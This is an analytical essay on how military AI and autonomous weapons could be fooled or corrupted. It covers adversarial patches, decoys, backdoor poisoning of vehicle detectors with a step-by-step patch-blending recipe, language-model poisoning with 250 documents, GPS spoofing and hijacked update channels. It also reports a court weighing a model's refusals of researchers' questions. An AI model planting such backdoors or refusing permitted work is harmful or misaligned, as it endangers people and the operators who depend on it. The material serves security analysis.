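Sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several kinds of sensor, makes an attack harder because a printed patch doesn't fool a radar and a corner reflector doesn't imitate a voice. If three sensors each err 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, two or more will err at once only 2.8 percent of the time.

The assumption of independence can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car, equipped with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Although nobody was attacking the car, its software changed its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that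 a majority vote may not be enough, and that the software should keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

How a weapon should combine its sensors depends on which mistake its designers most want to avoid. If any one sensor can trigger an attack, an enemy has to defeat all of them to hide a tank but only one to create a false target. If all the sensors must agree, the enemy can hide a tank by defeating one but has to fool all of them to create a false target. An army that cares most about not hitting civilians would require agreement and accept that more tanks will get away.

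Cheap drones often can't combine data from different sensors because they have only one camera and a hobbyist's computer. They can at least examine each image at several magnifications. Zhang and colleagues recommend this because an adversarial patch that works at one apparent size often fails at another.

### Making a weapon attack the wrong object

None of the RAND experiments tried to create a false target, the mistake that matters most in lethal decisions. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) distinguishes attacks that make an object vanish, attacks that make a model report an object that isn't there, and attacks that change an object's label. It studies patches, designed with full knowledge of a traffic-light detector, that make the detector read red as green or green as red. *SwitchPatch* (2025) also lists "appearing" attacks among the possible goals. The best-known physical example is a 3D-printed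 turtle from 2018 whose surface pattern made an image classifier label it a rifle.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to misdirecting a weapon. It attacked drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. If the person opens an umbrella with a suitable pattern, the tracking model locks onto a small part of the pattern and the box shrinks. The drone's software treats the smaller box as a sign that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

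Xie and colleagues tested three consumer drones without access to their models, flying each one ten times. In 60 percent of flights, they drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, but they never made it crash. Two lighter drones, which start only about two metres away, crashed in 60 and 80 percent of flights. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these products, the one that had transferred best between models in earlier tests. When the researchers knew the model, their best patterns succeeded every time, though in those trials a person carried the drone by hand.

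They also tested a defence that looks for inconsistencies in the model's output. It raised an alarm in 3.7 percent of normal cases, 66 percent of cases with an ordinary umbrella and 52 percent of cases with a pattern designed to evade the defence. An enemy could easily use ordinary umbrellas to defeat a weapon that aborted at every alarm.

This is good evidence that a printed pattern can change how a drone moves, even when the attacker has never seen its software, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons. The drones were following a person at short range, and drawing a strike drone closer would hardly protect its target. The pattern also didn't send any drone to a different target. A more relevant experiment would measure how often a military detector misclassifies a civilian truck as a tank when the truck carries a printed pattern. None of these studies did that.

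This kind of attack may be easier than hiding, because RAND's calculation about video frames also works in the other direction. Suppose a pattern makes the model mistake a truck for a tank in only 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, and with independent errors, the mistake occurs every 3.3 seconds on average. A weapon that attacks at the first detection would soon attack the truck. Designers can prevent this by requiring the same answer over many frames, but a real tank can then escape by spoiling only some of them. Designers face the same choice when they use several sensors.

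The enemy also has to put the pattern on or near the truck. That would be difficult with vehicles behind the other side's lines and fairly easy with civilian vehicles in territory the enemy controls. The enemy could do this to discredit the army that owns the weapon or, as Vignard suggested, to make that army ground the whole fleet.

### Decoys, paint and old tyres

Zhang and colleagues think that ordinary deception, which armies used against each other's observers long before machine learning, is often cheaper, more practical and more effective than a pattern optimised to fool a model. Wartime experience mostly supports this view.

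During the Kosovo war of 1999, Serbian forces stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a real bridge a few hundred metres away. Newsweek reported in 2000 that NATO aircraft had bombed the fake many times. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. A Ukrainian official supplied that number, and Ukraine had an interest in making the replicas sound successful.

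Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft covered in this way. A person would probably still recognise the bomber, so this cheap disguise may work mainly on software. Moore's remark is an expert's judgement and doesn't show that the tyres saved any aircraft.

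Decoys can also be more effective than patches have been so far. If five real launchers stand among 20 replicas that a weapon can't tell apart from them, only one attack in five hits a real launcher. To do as well, a patch would have to hide each launcher four times out of five. It would also have to be designed to fool the weapon's particular model, while replicas can be built without knowing anything about the model.

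Decoys fool people too, as they did in Kosovo and in the HIMARS case, where people chose the targets. Decoys count against delegating targeting to autonomous weapons only if the software is easier to fool than a person with the same video, or slower to learn. It may well be slower, because a pilot who has wasted a drone on a wooden launcher can warn the others that evening, whereas the software doesn't change until someone updates it.

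Attacking a decoy wastes a weapon, and if the decoy is beside an apartment building, the attack can also kill people even if the software works exactly as designed. An army that lets software choose targets relies on the limits it set beforehand to prevent such deaths.

### Testing the weapon instead of the model

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) that could answer some of these questions. DARPA states on the programme's page that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The programme aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

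According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER will last 24 months and include a series of exercises on systems that developers have already built. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants to know how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that red teams may tamper with a model's software environment and with what its sensors record, and that the program excludes language models. Such exercises test whether an enemy can fool a deployed system much more directly than another experiment on model cars would, although the results will add little to public debate if they stay classified.

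To settle the dispute, an exercise would have to measure wrong attacks as well as missed targets. An army could take a real weapon, remove the warhead and fly it repeatedly over a range with military vehicles, civilian trucks and ambulances. A red team would change nothing on some flights and on others use plain tarpaulins, decoys, patterns designed without access to the model, or patterns designed with a stolen copy. Experienced pilots would watch the same video and choose targets under the same time pressure, without knowing which flights the red team had altered.

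It would take about 300 flights without a wrong attack to show that the true rate is probably below 1 percent, by the same calculation that gave 13.3 percent for 21 failures. The red team would also need time to learn from its failures, and the weapon's owners time to update the model, because a single round would favour whichever side was better prepared.

If the optimised patterns worked no better than tarpaulins even with the stolen weights, attacks on the model would add little to ordinary camouflage, and an army could worry less about theft of the weights. If the decoys fooled the pilots as often as they fooled the software, they would give no reason to keep the pilots. The strongest evidence for the manipulation argument would be a pattern that repeatedly made the weapon attack an ambulance while the pilots left it alone.

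## Whether a model can be corrupted before it reaches the weapon

An attacker has to search for a pattern that fools a finished model, but someone who can interfere with training can choose the pattern first and train the model to respond to it. The weapon's owners then install the corrupted model themselves. This attack requires access to the training data, the model file or the people who supply them, perhaps years before the weapon flies.

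### How a backdoor gets into an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives each box a class, such as tank or truck. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, points out that an attacker can interfere with either task. The detector might then give an object the wrong class, put the box in the wrong place, report far too many objects or miss real ones.

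In the kind of attack they studied, the defender trains on images that an adversary has secretly altered:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, usually a small square patch with a distinctive pattern, and a target class, such as "military truck".
2. They add the patch to a share of the training images. Each pixel x under the patch becomes (1 − α)x + αp, where p is the patch's own pixel. With α = 0.8, the value in the TNO study, a faint trace of the scene shows through. They also change the labels on these images to the target class.
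3. The defender trains the model as usual. On the altered images, the shapes of the vehicles point to the original labels, so relying on shape alone makes the model wrong. The patch is what these images have in common, and training adjusts the weights until the patch counts for more than the vehicle's shape.
4. The defender tests the model on images without the patch. If the attack has worked as intended, the model does well and the defender approves it.
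5. In the field, the attacker fixes a printed patch to a vehicle or building, and the model reports the target class.

If an attacker alters training images and mislabels them, a reviewer who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct and makes only subtle changes to the images, so the tampering is much harder to notice.

An enemy might plant a trigger without touching the defender's computers, by choosing how its own vehicles look. If nearly every tank in the training footage carried the same painted symbol, the model might learn to rely on the symbol and later mistake a civilian truck with the same symbol for a tank. The training images would all be authentic and correctly labelled. It is uncertain whether this would work on a model trained on varied footage. Developers could check for this reliance by painting out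 the symbol in some test images and seeing whether the model still finds the tanks.

### A test on military vehicles

Large public datasets of military vehicles are scarce, so Liezenga and colleagues made a small one from images available online. Its 1,456 images contain 2,438 labelled objects, each a civilian car, a military truck or a military tank. They took two public detectors already trained on other images, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and trained them further on this dataset. They poisoned 20 to 40 percent of the training images with a modified version of an attack called BadDet, to make the detectors report military trucks.

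The table gives the patch size that worked best in each case. Attack success is the share of patched test samples that the model wrongly put in the target class. The F1 score combines how many of the objects the model finds with how often its detections are correct.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 score on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
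| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The poisoned models did not pass ordinary tests. With 30 percent of the images poisoned, the F1 score on clean images fell by about 15 points, which a developer would almost certainly notice. The models also put many clean images in the target class, often at about the same rate as patched images or a higher one. They seem to have learned mostly from the wrong labels and only a little, if at all, from the patch.

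Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to the BadDet backdoor attack, but they describe poisoning attacks on object detectors as underdeveloped. Their results support the second statement better than the first. They show that an enemy who can mislabel a third of the training data can spoil a detector, but they give little evidence of a hidden backdoor. To measure the backdoor, they would have to run the same test images with and without the patch that triggers it and report the difference.

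The attack may work better on other data. In its original tests on everyday photographs, BadDet had success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 percent with 30 percent of the images poisoned. The TNO images mostly show vehicles seen from the ground, and the researchers added the patches digitally, so the study doesn't show what a printed patch would do to a drone's detector.

### Finding the poisoned images

The same team built a tool, also called AutoDetect, that searches a dataset for patches before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This one was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds natural scenes fairly well and artificial patches badly. The tool slides a small window over each image, averages the reconstruction error inside the window and records the highest average. It flags the image if that value is unusually high compared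 with those from images known to be clean.

The researchers measured how often AutoDetect would rate a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles and 0.965 and 0.970 on two sets of everyday photographs. PAD, an earlier method designed to locate and remove patches, scored 0.902 on the vehicles but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the photographs. Methods from factory inspection, which were designed for near-identical products where any difference is likely to be a defect, did much worse. One of them, PaDiM, scored 0.538 on the vehicles, and three others were no better than guessing on the one photograph set where the team tried them.

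Half the images in these tests were poisoned, which makes the task look easier than it would usually be. AutoDetect correctly classified 95 percent of the images in one of the photograph sets. If it missed 5 percent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones in a dataset of 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. The tool could still be useful, since a person can check 590 images much faster than 10,000.

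The tool's main weakness is small patches. On patches 10 pixels wide, it did barely better than guessing, and matching the window to the patch raised its score only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches affect a model much, but the best attack on YOLOv10 with 30 percent poisoning used a 10-pixel patch, although the wrong labels may also explain that result. The researchers don't expect the tool to catch poisoning without patches. They also did not retrain a detector on the cleaned data to see whether the attack stopped working.

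### How few poisoned examples are enough

A joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic suggests that attackers may be able to corrupt a language model by altering only a small part of its training data. By contrast, an attacker who had to alter a fifth of a large dataset would rarely succeed unnoticed. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that 250 tampered documents opened a backdoor, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones, even though their training data included much more clean text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

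ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* says the word "sudo", a computer command, triggered the model to produce gibberish. It says the attack works on language models of any size, but the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest models in use.

The number 250 doesn't carry over directly to a weapon's object detector. Twenty percent of the whole TNO dataset would be 291 images, roughly the number of documents in the language-model study, yet the attack succeeded in at most 10 percent of cases. Producing gibberish after one particular word is also simple to learn. A detector would have to recognise a patch at different sizes and angles and in different light, and then give a specific wrong answer.

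However, a cleverer attack might need fewer poisoned images than BadDet. Liezenga and colleagues note that clean-label attacks on image classifiers already work with lower poisoning rates, and they expect much greater risks if someone adapts them to object detection. Adding a million clean images to a weapon's training data may therefore not make a few hundred poisoned ones harmless.

The result applies more directly to the language models that armed forces use for analysis and planning. The Pentagon, for example, gives its staff access to commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform.

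### Faults in a model that someone else trained

A developer can check every military image and still inherit a backdoor from a public model used as a starting point. Smith and Ingram describe the risk from such poisoned models and from model files that contain ordinary malware. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These models used a file format that can run code when someone opens the file. Malicious models that exploited the same weakness were still appearing a year later, partly because developers cared more about performance than security.

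Attackers can also exploit compression. Researchers have built models, including object detectors, with backdoors that activate when the weights are rounded so that the model can run on a small computer.

For example, suppose a model adds two weights of 0.4 and reports an object when the total is above 0.5. The total is 0.8, so it reports the object. If the developer rounds both weights to the nearest whole number, each becomes 0, and the model misses the object. Real compression uses much finer steps, but an attacker can set many weights so that their rounding errors all shift the total in the same direction.

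The uncompressed model may pass every test because the fault appears only after compression. Developers can easily guard against part of this risk by testing the exact file the weapon will run, on the same kind of computer. They will still miss the fault if it also needs a patch they don't know about.

### Seeding the data behind targeting advice

Decision-support systems may be easier for an enemy to corrupt, because many of them use data that the armed forces didn't produce. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from the military's own drones and sensors with data from satellites, data brokers and social media, according to the Brennan Center. Anyone can post a forged document or a synthetic photograph online, which is easier than altering the sensor records in another army's databases.

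*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that this risk comes with the benefits. More data generally makes a system more effective, so militaries have a reason to mix secret, commercial and public sources. The article gives the example of a Chinese commercial ship that the US military nearly boarded after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to both intercepted signals and open data. In their account, nobody planted the false lead. The case shows that an error in such a system can bring a military close to using force, which a deliberate forgery would also need to do.

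Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, distinguishes data poisoning from hacking and propaganda. Someone who poisons data may only have to leave false material where a system will later collect it, whereas a hacker usually needs access to a protected system and a propagandist needs people to see the message. An analyst using the system may never see the original material, only a summary or recommendation based on it.

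Hershkovitz says data poisoning is no longer hypothetical and presents four cases. In 2016, users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. The pro-Russian Pravda network has placed propaganda in Wikipedia and elsewhere, where AI developers may collect it. The other two cases come from research, one concerning Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of image links, and the other showing that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin.

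These cases are good evidence that outsiders can get material into AI systems. ExecutiveGov also reports that researchers found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the Pravda network. But none of the four cases involved a military targeting system, and a chatbot citing propaganda doesn't show that planted material could lead to an air strike. A targeting system can also check public claims against data from sensors that an enemy doesn't control.

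That comparison works only if the sources are independent. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems increasingly rely on the same references, so an analyst who checks the system's advice may find the same false claim elsewhere. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists misidentified targets and unintended escalation among the possible results, even when a person is formally in control.

False data is easier to remove from a database that the system searches than from a model that has learned from it. If the owners delete a forged report from the database, the system stops using it, but deleting the report from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Hershkovitz describes methods for removing learned material as immature and costly. He is also concerned about dormant poisoning, which has no effect until a crisis or a chosen trigger, so a model that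 has given good advice for a long time may still be poisoned.

Governments may see data poisoning as an opportunity as well as a threat. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI. Poisoning public datasets would be risky, because American and allied developers may use them too.

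### Weapons that go on learning in service

An enemy has more chances to poison a model that keeps learning after delivery. Some of the training then takes place where the enemy can influence the data, and developers may be unable to check that data before the model learns from it.

Suppose a surveillance drone labels its own images and trains on them. If it mistakes a decoy for a tank, it adds the decoy to its examples of tanks and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. An enemy who notices this can put out more decoys. Most strike drones destroy themselves before they can pass on much, so the danger is greater for aircraft that return or share what they learn in flight.

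Sharing can spread the fault. In the simplest form of federated learning, a server averages the model changes from n devices:

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Here w stands for the current weights and Δᵢ for the changes from device i. With 100 devices, each normally has a 1 percent influence on the result. But an enemy who controls one device and makes its changes 100 times larger than normal can influence the shared model about as much as all the other devices together. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each device's changes, though an enemy could still shift the model gradually with changes of normal size.

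Civilian AI assistants have a related problem. ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* describes how an attacker can plant a false fact in an assistant's memory, which may affect its behaviour weeks later. So far security researchers, not criminals, have carried out most of these attacks. In a better-known case, outsiders corrupted the chatbot Tay through what it learned from them. But Tay's users could talk to it directly, whereas an enemy can influence a drone mostly through what its camera picks up.

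The safest approach is to keep the model fixed during a mission and retrain it at a base on data that people have checked. This slows the adaptation that supporters of delegation rely on to stay ahead of the enemy. An army could compromise by letting devices collect new examples immediately but train on them only after someone has reviewed a sample. It would also have to protect the channel that delivers the updated model.

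### What the defences can catch

Ordinary security measures help only partly. A poisoned image, for example, may arrive through an approved channel from someone authorized to upload it. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity* notes that access controls and encryption don't solve the problem of poisoned training data, which has to be filtered, and that backdoors in neural networks also need new protections.

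Data provenance is a record of where each item of data came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. It lets developers remove everything from a source they no longer trust and retrain the model. It doesn't help them detect an unaltered photograph of a vehicle that the enemy painted to mislead the model.

Spot checks work well against crude attacks. If an attacker has mislabelled 20 percent of the images and a reviewer examines 50 at random, the chance of missing all the bad ones is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. But if 250 items in a million are bad, a reviewer who checks 1,000 at random will miss all of them 78 percent of the time. These odds hold only if the reviewer can recognise a bad item, which a clean-label attack is designed to prevent.

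Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures for models, which let a user confirm that nobody has changed a file since its developer signed it. Signatures are very effective against tampering between the developer and the weapon. An army can test this by altering files at different points in the delivery and checking that every weapon rejects them. But if the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it, the signature will still be valid.

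That leaves backdoor scanning, in which the defender examines a finished model for planted behaviour. The methods that Vassilev and colleagues list mostly target image classifiers and fixed triggers, so their success there is little evidence that they would find an unfamiliar trigger in a detector. Hershkovitz considers model audits expensive and likely to miss small, well-placed distortions. He recommends combining several defences and assuming that some poisoning will get through.

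A scanner should be tested on models that its operators don't know to be clean or poisoned. The US intelligence research programme TrojAI has run contests in which teams try to tell the two apart. For weapons, the poisoned models should be compressed object detectors, with triggers that include printed patches, painted symbols and clean-label changes. The people who poison them should know how the scanner works, because a real enemy might. If the scanner found all of 59 poisoned models, testers could be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than 5 percent in future, as long as the attacks resembled those in the trial.

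False alarms would delay few new versions. An army that retrains its model every three weeks approves about 17 versions a year, so a scanner that wrongly rejects 5 percent of clean models would delay roughly one good version a year.

### When the supplier is the suspect

A supplier could corrupt a model without breaking into anything, since it trains the model and may also deliver its updates. This became a legal issue in the United States in 2026, when the government treated the American company Anthropic as a risk to its own customer.

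Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government rejected any restrictions, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic wrote in a court brief (2026) that it had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

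The government argued that Anthropic's software was "subject to manipulation" by the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government use, after deployment. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission and didn't want to second-guess operational decisions. He said the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

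The two courts ruled differently. In August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under the law on sabotage by an "adversary" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The court noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with the company, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

On September 25, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the way Anthropic trained the model could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the court considered updates Anthropic could in theory send.

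The court relied on two main pieces of evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). First, Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem the company later fixed. Second, Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought the law required it. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the designation remains in force for now.

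The ruling is weak evidence about sabotage, because the majority asked only whether the government's concern was reasonable and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on how to read the law. The harm at issue was also a refusal, which users notice immediately and which stops the software from helping with an attack, whereas a backdoor is hidden and could cause an attack on the wrong target. The ruling is better evidence that a supplier's choices in training can matter to an army long after delivery.

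Where a model runs affects how much power its supplier keeps. If it runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier may be able to change or withdraw it at any time. If the army runs it on its own computers, the army can refuse updates until it has tested them, keep the previous version and arrange a second supplier. It can also test for refusals by giving the model thousands of realistic requests before an operation.

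These measures do much less against a backdoor that the supplier planted during training. The supplier has the data and signs the file, so provenance records and signatures are only as trustworthy as the supplier. An army that doesn't trust any supplier could train its own models, but Liezenga and colleagues say developing military detectors without public models or data is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible.

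## Whether attackers can take control of weapons in service

Attackers can interfere with a weapon in service using the same methods they use against other computers, such as guessing a password, reading an unencrypted message or sending a false command. None of these requires an understanding of machine learning. The manipulation argument depends on how often these methods work and how many weapons one success would affect.

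### Weak passwords and slow patches

The most detailed public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports by the Pentagon's own test teams, which simulated attacks on weapons in the later stages of development between 2012 and 2017. In nearly every major weapon programme they tested, the teams found flaws that could have ruined a mission.

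Most of the methods were simple. One team of two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software whose default passwords nobody had changed, so the testers looked them up online. One system gave ordinary users limited rights but didn't encrypt its internal messages, so a user could read an administrator's password in them and log in with it.

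Operators often failed to notice the intruders. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system, but its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed. A third set off the intrusion alarm, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. These failures weaken the adaptation argument, which depends on an army noticing quickly when something has gone wrong.

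The tests don't show how often an enemy could aim or fire a weapon. GAO kept its examples vague for security reasons and describes no test in which a team did either. One weapon kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could physically reach it. Some programme officials complained that testers got more information than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that an enemy could spend months or years on an attack, while most tests lasted days or weeks and one team had only 41 hours.

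GAO gives reasons to doubt that developers fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. In one retest, a team found that developers had corrected only 1 of 20 known flaws. Patching a weapon is also riskier than patching an office computer, because a bad update could bring down an aircraft. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but testing a patch fully could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular locations. RAND's estimate that a fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install is therefore more plausible for cheap drones than for aircraft or missiles.

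More recent results are mixed. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, rates six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, the office had rated only 40 of 132 systems survivable. The rise from 30 to 50 percent could reflect better security, but with only 12 systems it could easily be due to chance or a different mix of weapons. The ratings also cover other threats, such as enemy fire.

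Attackers also have to reach a weapon before they can exploit its flaws. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites a 2021 Pentagon briefing that disclosed security problems in a guided missile, a tactical radio, a missile-warning system and the B-2 bomber. But it also cites a report from the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, which argues that weapons have few connections for an attacker to use and often contain unusual technology. GAO, however, points out that a weapon with no internet connection may be linked to another system that has one, and that attackers can also get in through the weapon's radio and radar receivers.

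### A network that connects the weapons

Armed forces are adding such links. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), for example, shares live data among soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which leads work on one prototype, says soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions during a live exercise with it in 2025.

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. One outside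 company's application had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three other applications each had more than 200 flaws that the Army still needed to assess.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Its partner Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing security flaws. None of these statements rules out that the memo was accurate when Chiulli wrote it.

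The Army has since described much tighter security. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that officials now scan every application before it joins the network and keep scanning it afterwards. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Several of the Pentagon test teams in GAO's 2018 review encountered much weaker detection. However, Axios' account comes from the Army and doesn't include what the investigators found. The network also combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, any of which might introduce a new flaw.

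An independent security audit would be more convincing, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) covers the programme's cost and schedule rather than its security. According to GAO, the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal year 2032. After an exercise in early 2026, the Army's own evaluators put off reviewing the system's vulnerabilities until later tests.

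### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a false signal that arrives a millionth of a second late makes a satellite seem about 300 metres further away. In a form of spoofing, an attacker imitates several satellites with consistent false signals and can make the receiver report a position the attacker has chosen.

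An attacker who sends false position signals to a weapon's receiver can make the autopilot steer it off course. If a drone is on course but its receiver reports that it has drifted 100 metres east, the autopilot moves it 100 metres west. Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tested this in 2012 on a small helicopter drone that relied on unencrypted civilian signals. From several hundred metres away, they made the hovering drone descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

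Spoofing could also defeat a limit on where an autonomous weapon may attack. Suppose commanders allow a weapon to choose targets only inside an area that ends two kilometres from a town. If false signals shift its reported position by three kilometres, the weapon can search the nearest streets of the town while its software calculates that it is still inside the permitted area. Nobody has altered the map, the model or the code, so inspectors would find nothing wrong with the software.

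Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an enemy can't generate without the key. The enemy can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay, although this gives less control over the position the receiver reports. A weapon can also check its satellite position against its motion sensors or images of the terrain, and ignore satellite signals that don't match. But motion sensors become less accurate during a flight, so an attacker who shifts the reported position slowly may stay within their margin of error.

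### False commands

For a weapon to accept a false command over its datalink, an enemy has to make the command pass for one from the weapon's operator. Authentication prevents simple forgeries. The operator's computer uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each command and sends the two together. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the command if the codes differ. If the code is 128 bits long, a random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Adding a running number to every message also lets the weapon reject a genuine command that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

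Authentication shows only that the sender had the key. In one test that GAO reviewed, a team took over the operators' terminals. Commands from a hijacked terminal would carry valid codes. If a whole fleet shares one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured weapon can command all the others, so giving each weapon its own key is much safer.

The weapon also has to process a message before it can check the code, and a flaw in that processing may let a malformed message do damage. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, covering fiscal year 2023, reports that relatively simple attacks in radio signals caused critical disruptions to missions. It also reports that most of the commands assessed had effective outer defences, but testers who got past them usually succeeded. Disrupting a mission is easier than taking over a weapon, and the public version of the report doesn't reveal which systems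 the attacks affected.

### Malicious updates

An update can change everything a weapon does, so the update channel may be the most valuable one to attack. Developers usually protect it with code signing. They sign each update with a private key, and the weapon checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. An enemy who extracts the public key from a captured weapon therefore can't use it to forge an update for the rest of the fleet.

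As with a backdoored model, the signature doesn't help if an attacker tampers with the software before the developer signs it. In 2020, hackers did this at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and as many as 18,000 customers received the signed update. An attacker might also steal the private key, or send a weapon an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Weapons can be programmed to refuse old versions, but a stolen key is harder to deal with, because the army has to get a new public key to every weapon, some of which it can't reach.

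An attacker who breaks into the system that manages a fleet may be able to send commands through it without forging anything. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the network through which the satellite company Viasat managed its customers' modems. They disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe by sending commands that overwrote part of their memory. Ukraine's armed forces were among the users, and Western governments blamed Russia.

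### Confirmed takeovers and claims

None of the best-documented incidents involved an enemy taking over an armed weapon and choosing its target. In 2009, it emerged that Iraqi militants had used cheap commercial software to record unencrypted video from American Predator drones. They could watch the video but not steer the drones. In 2011, malware infected ground computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly armed drones remotely. The US Air Force said the malware was designed to steal login details and had not affected the separate system that controls the aircraft.

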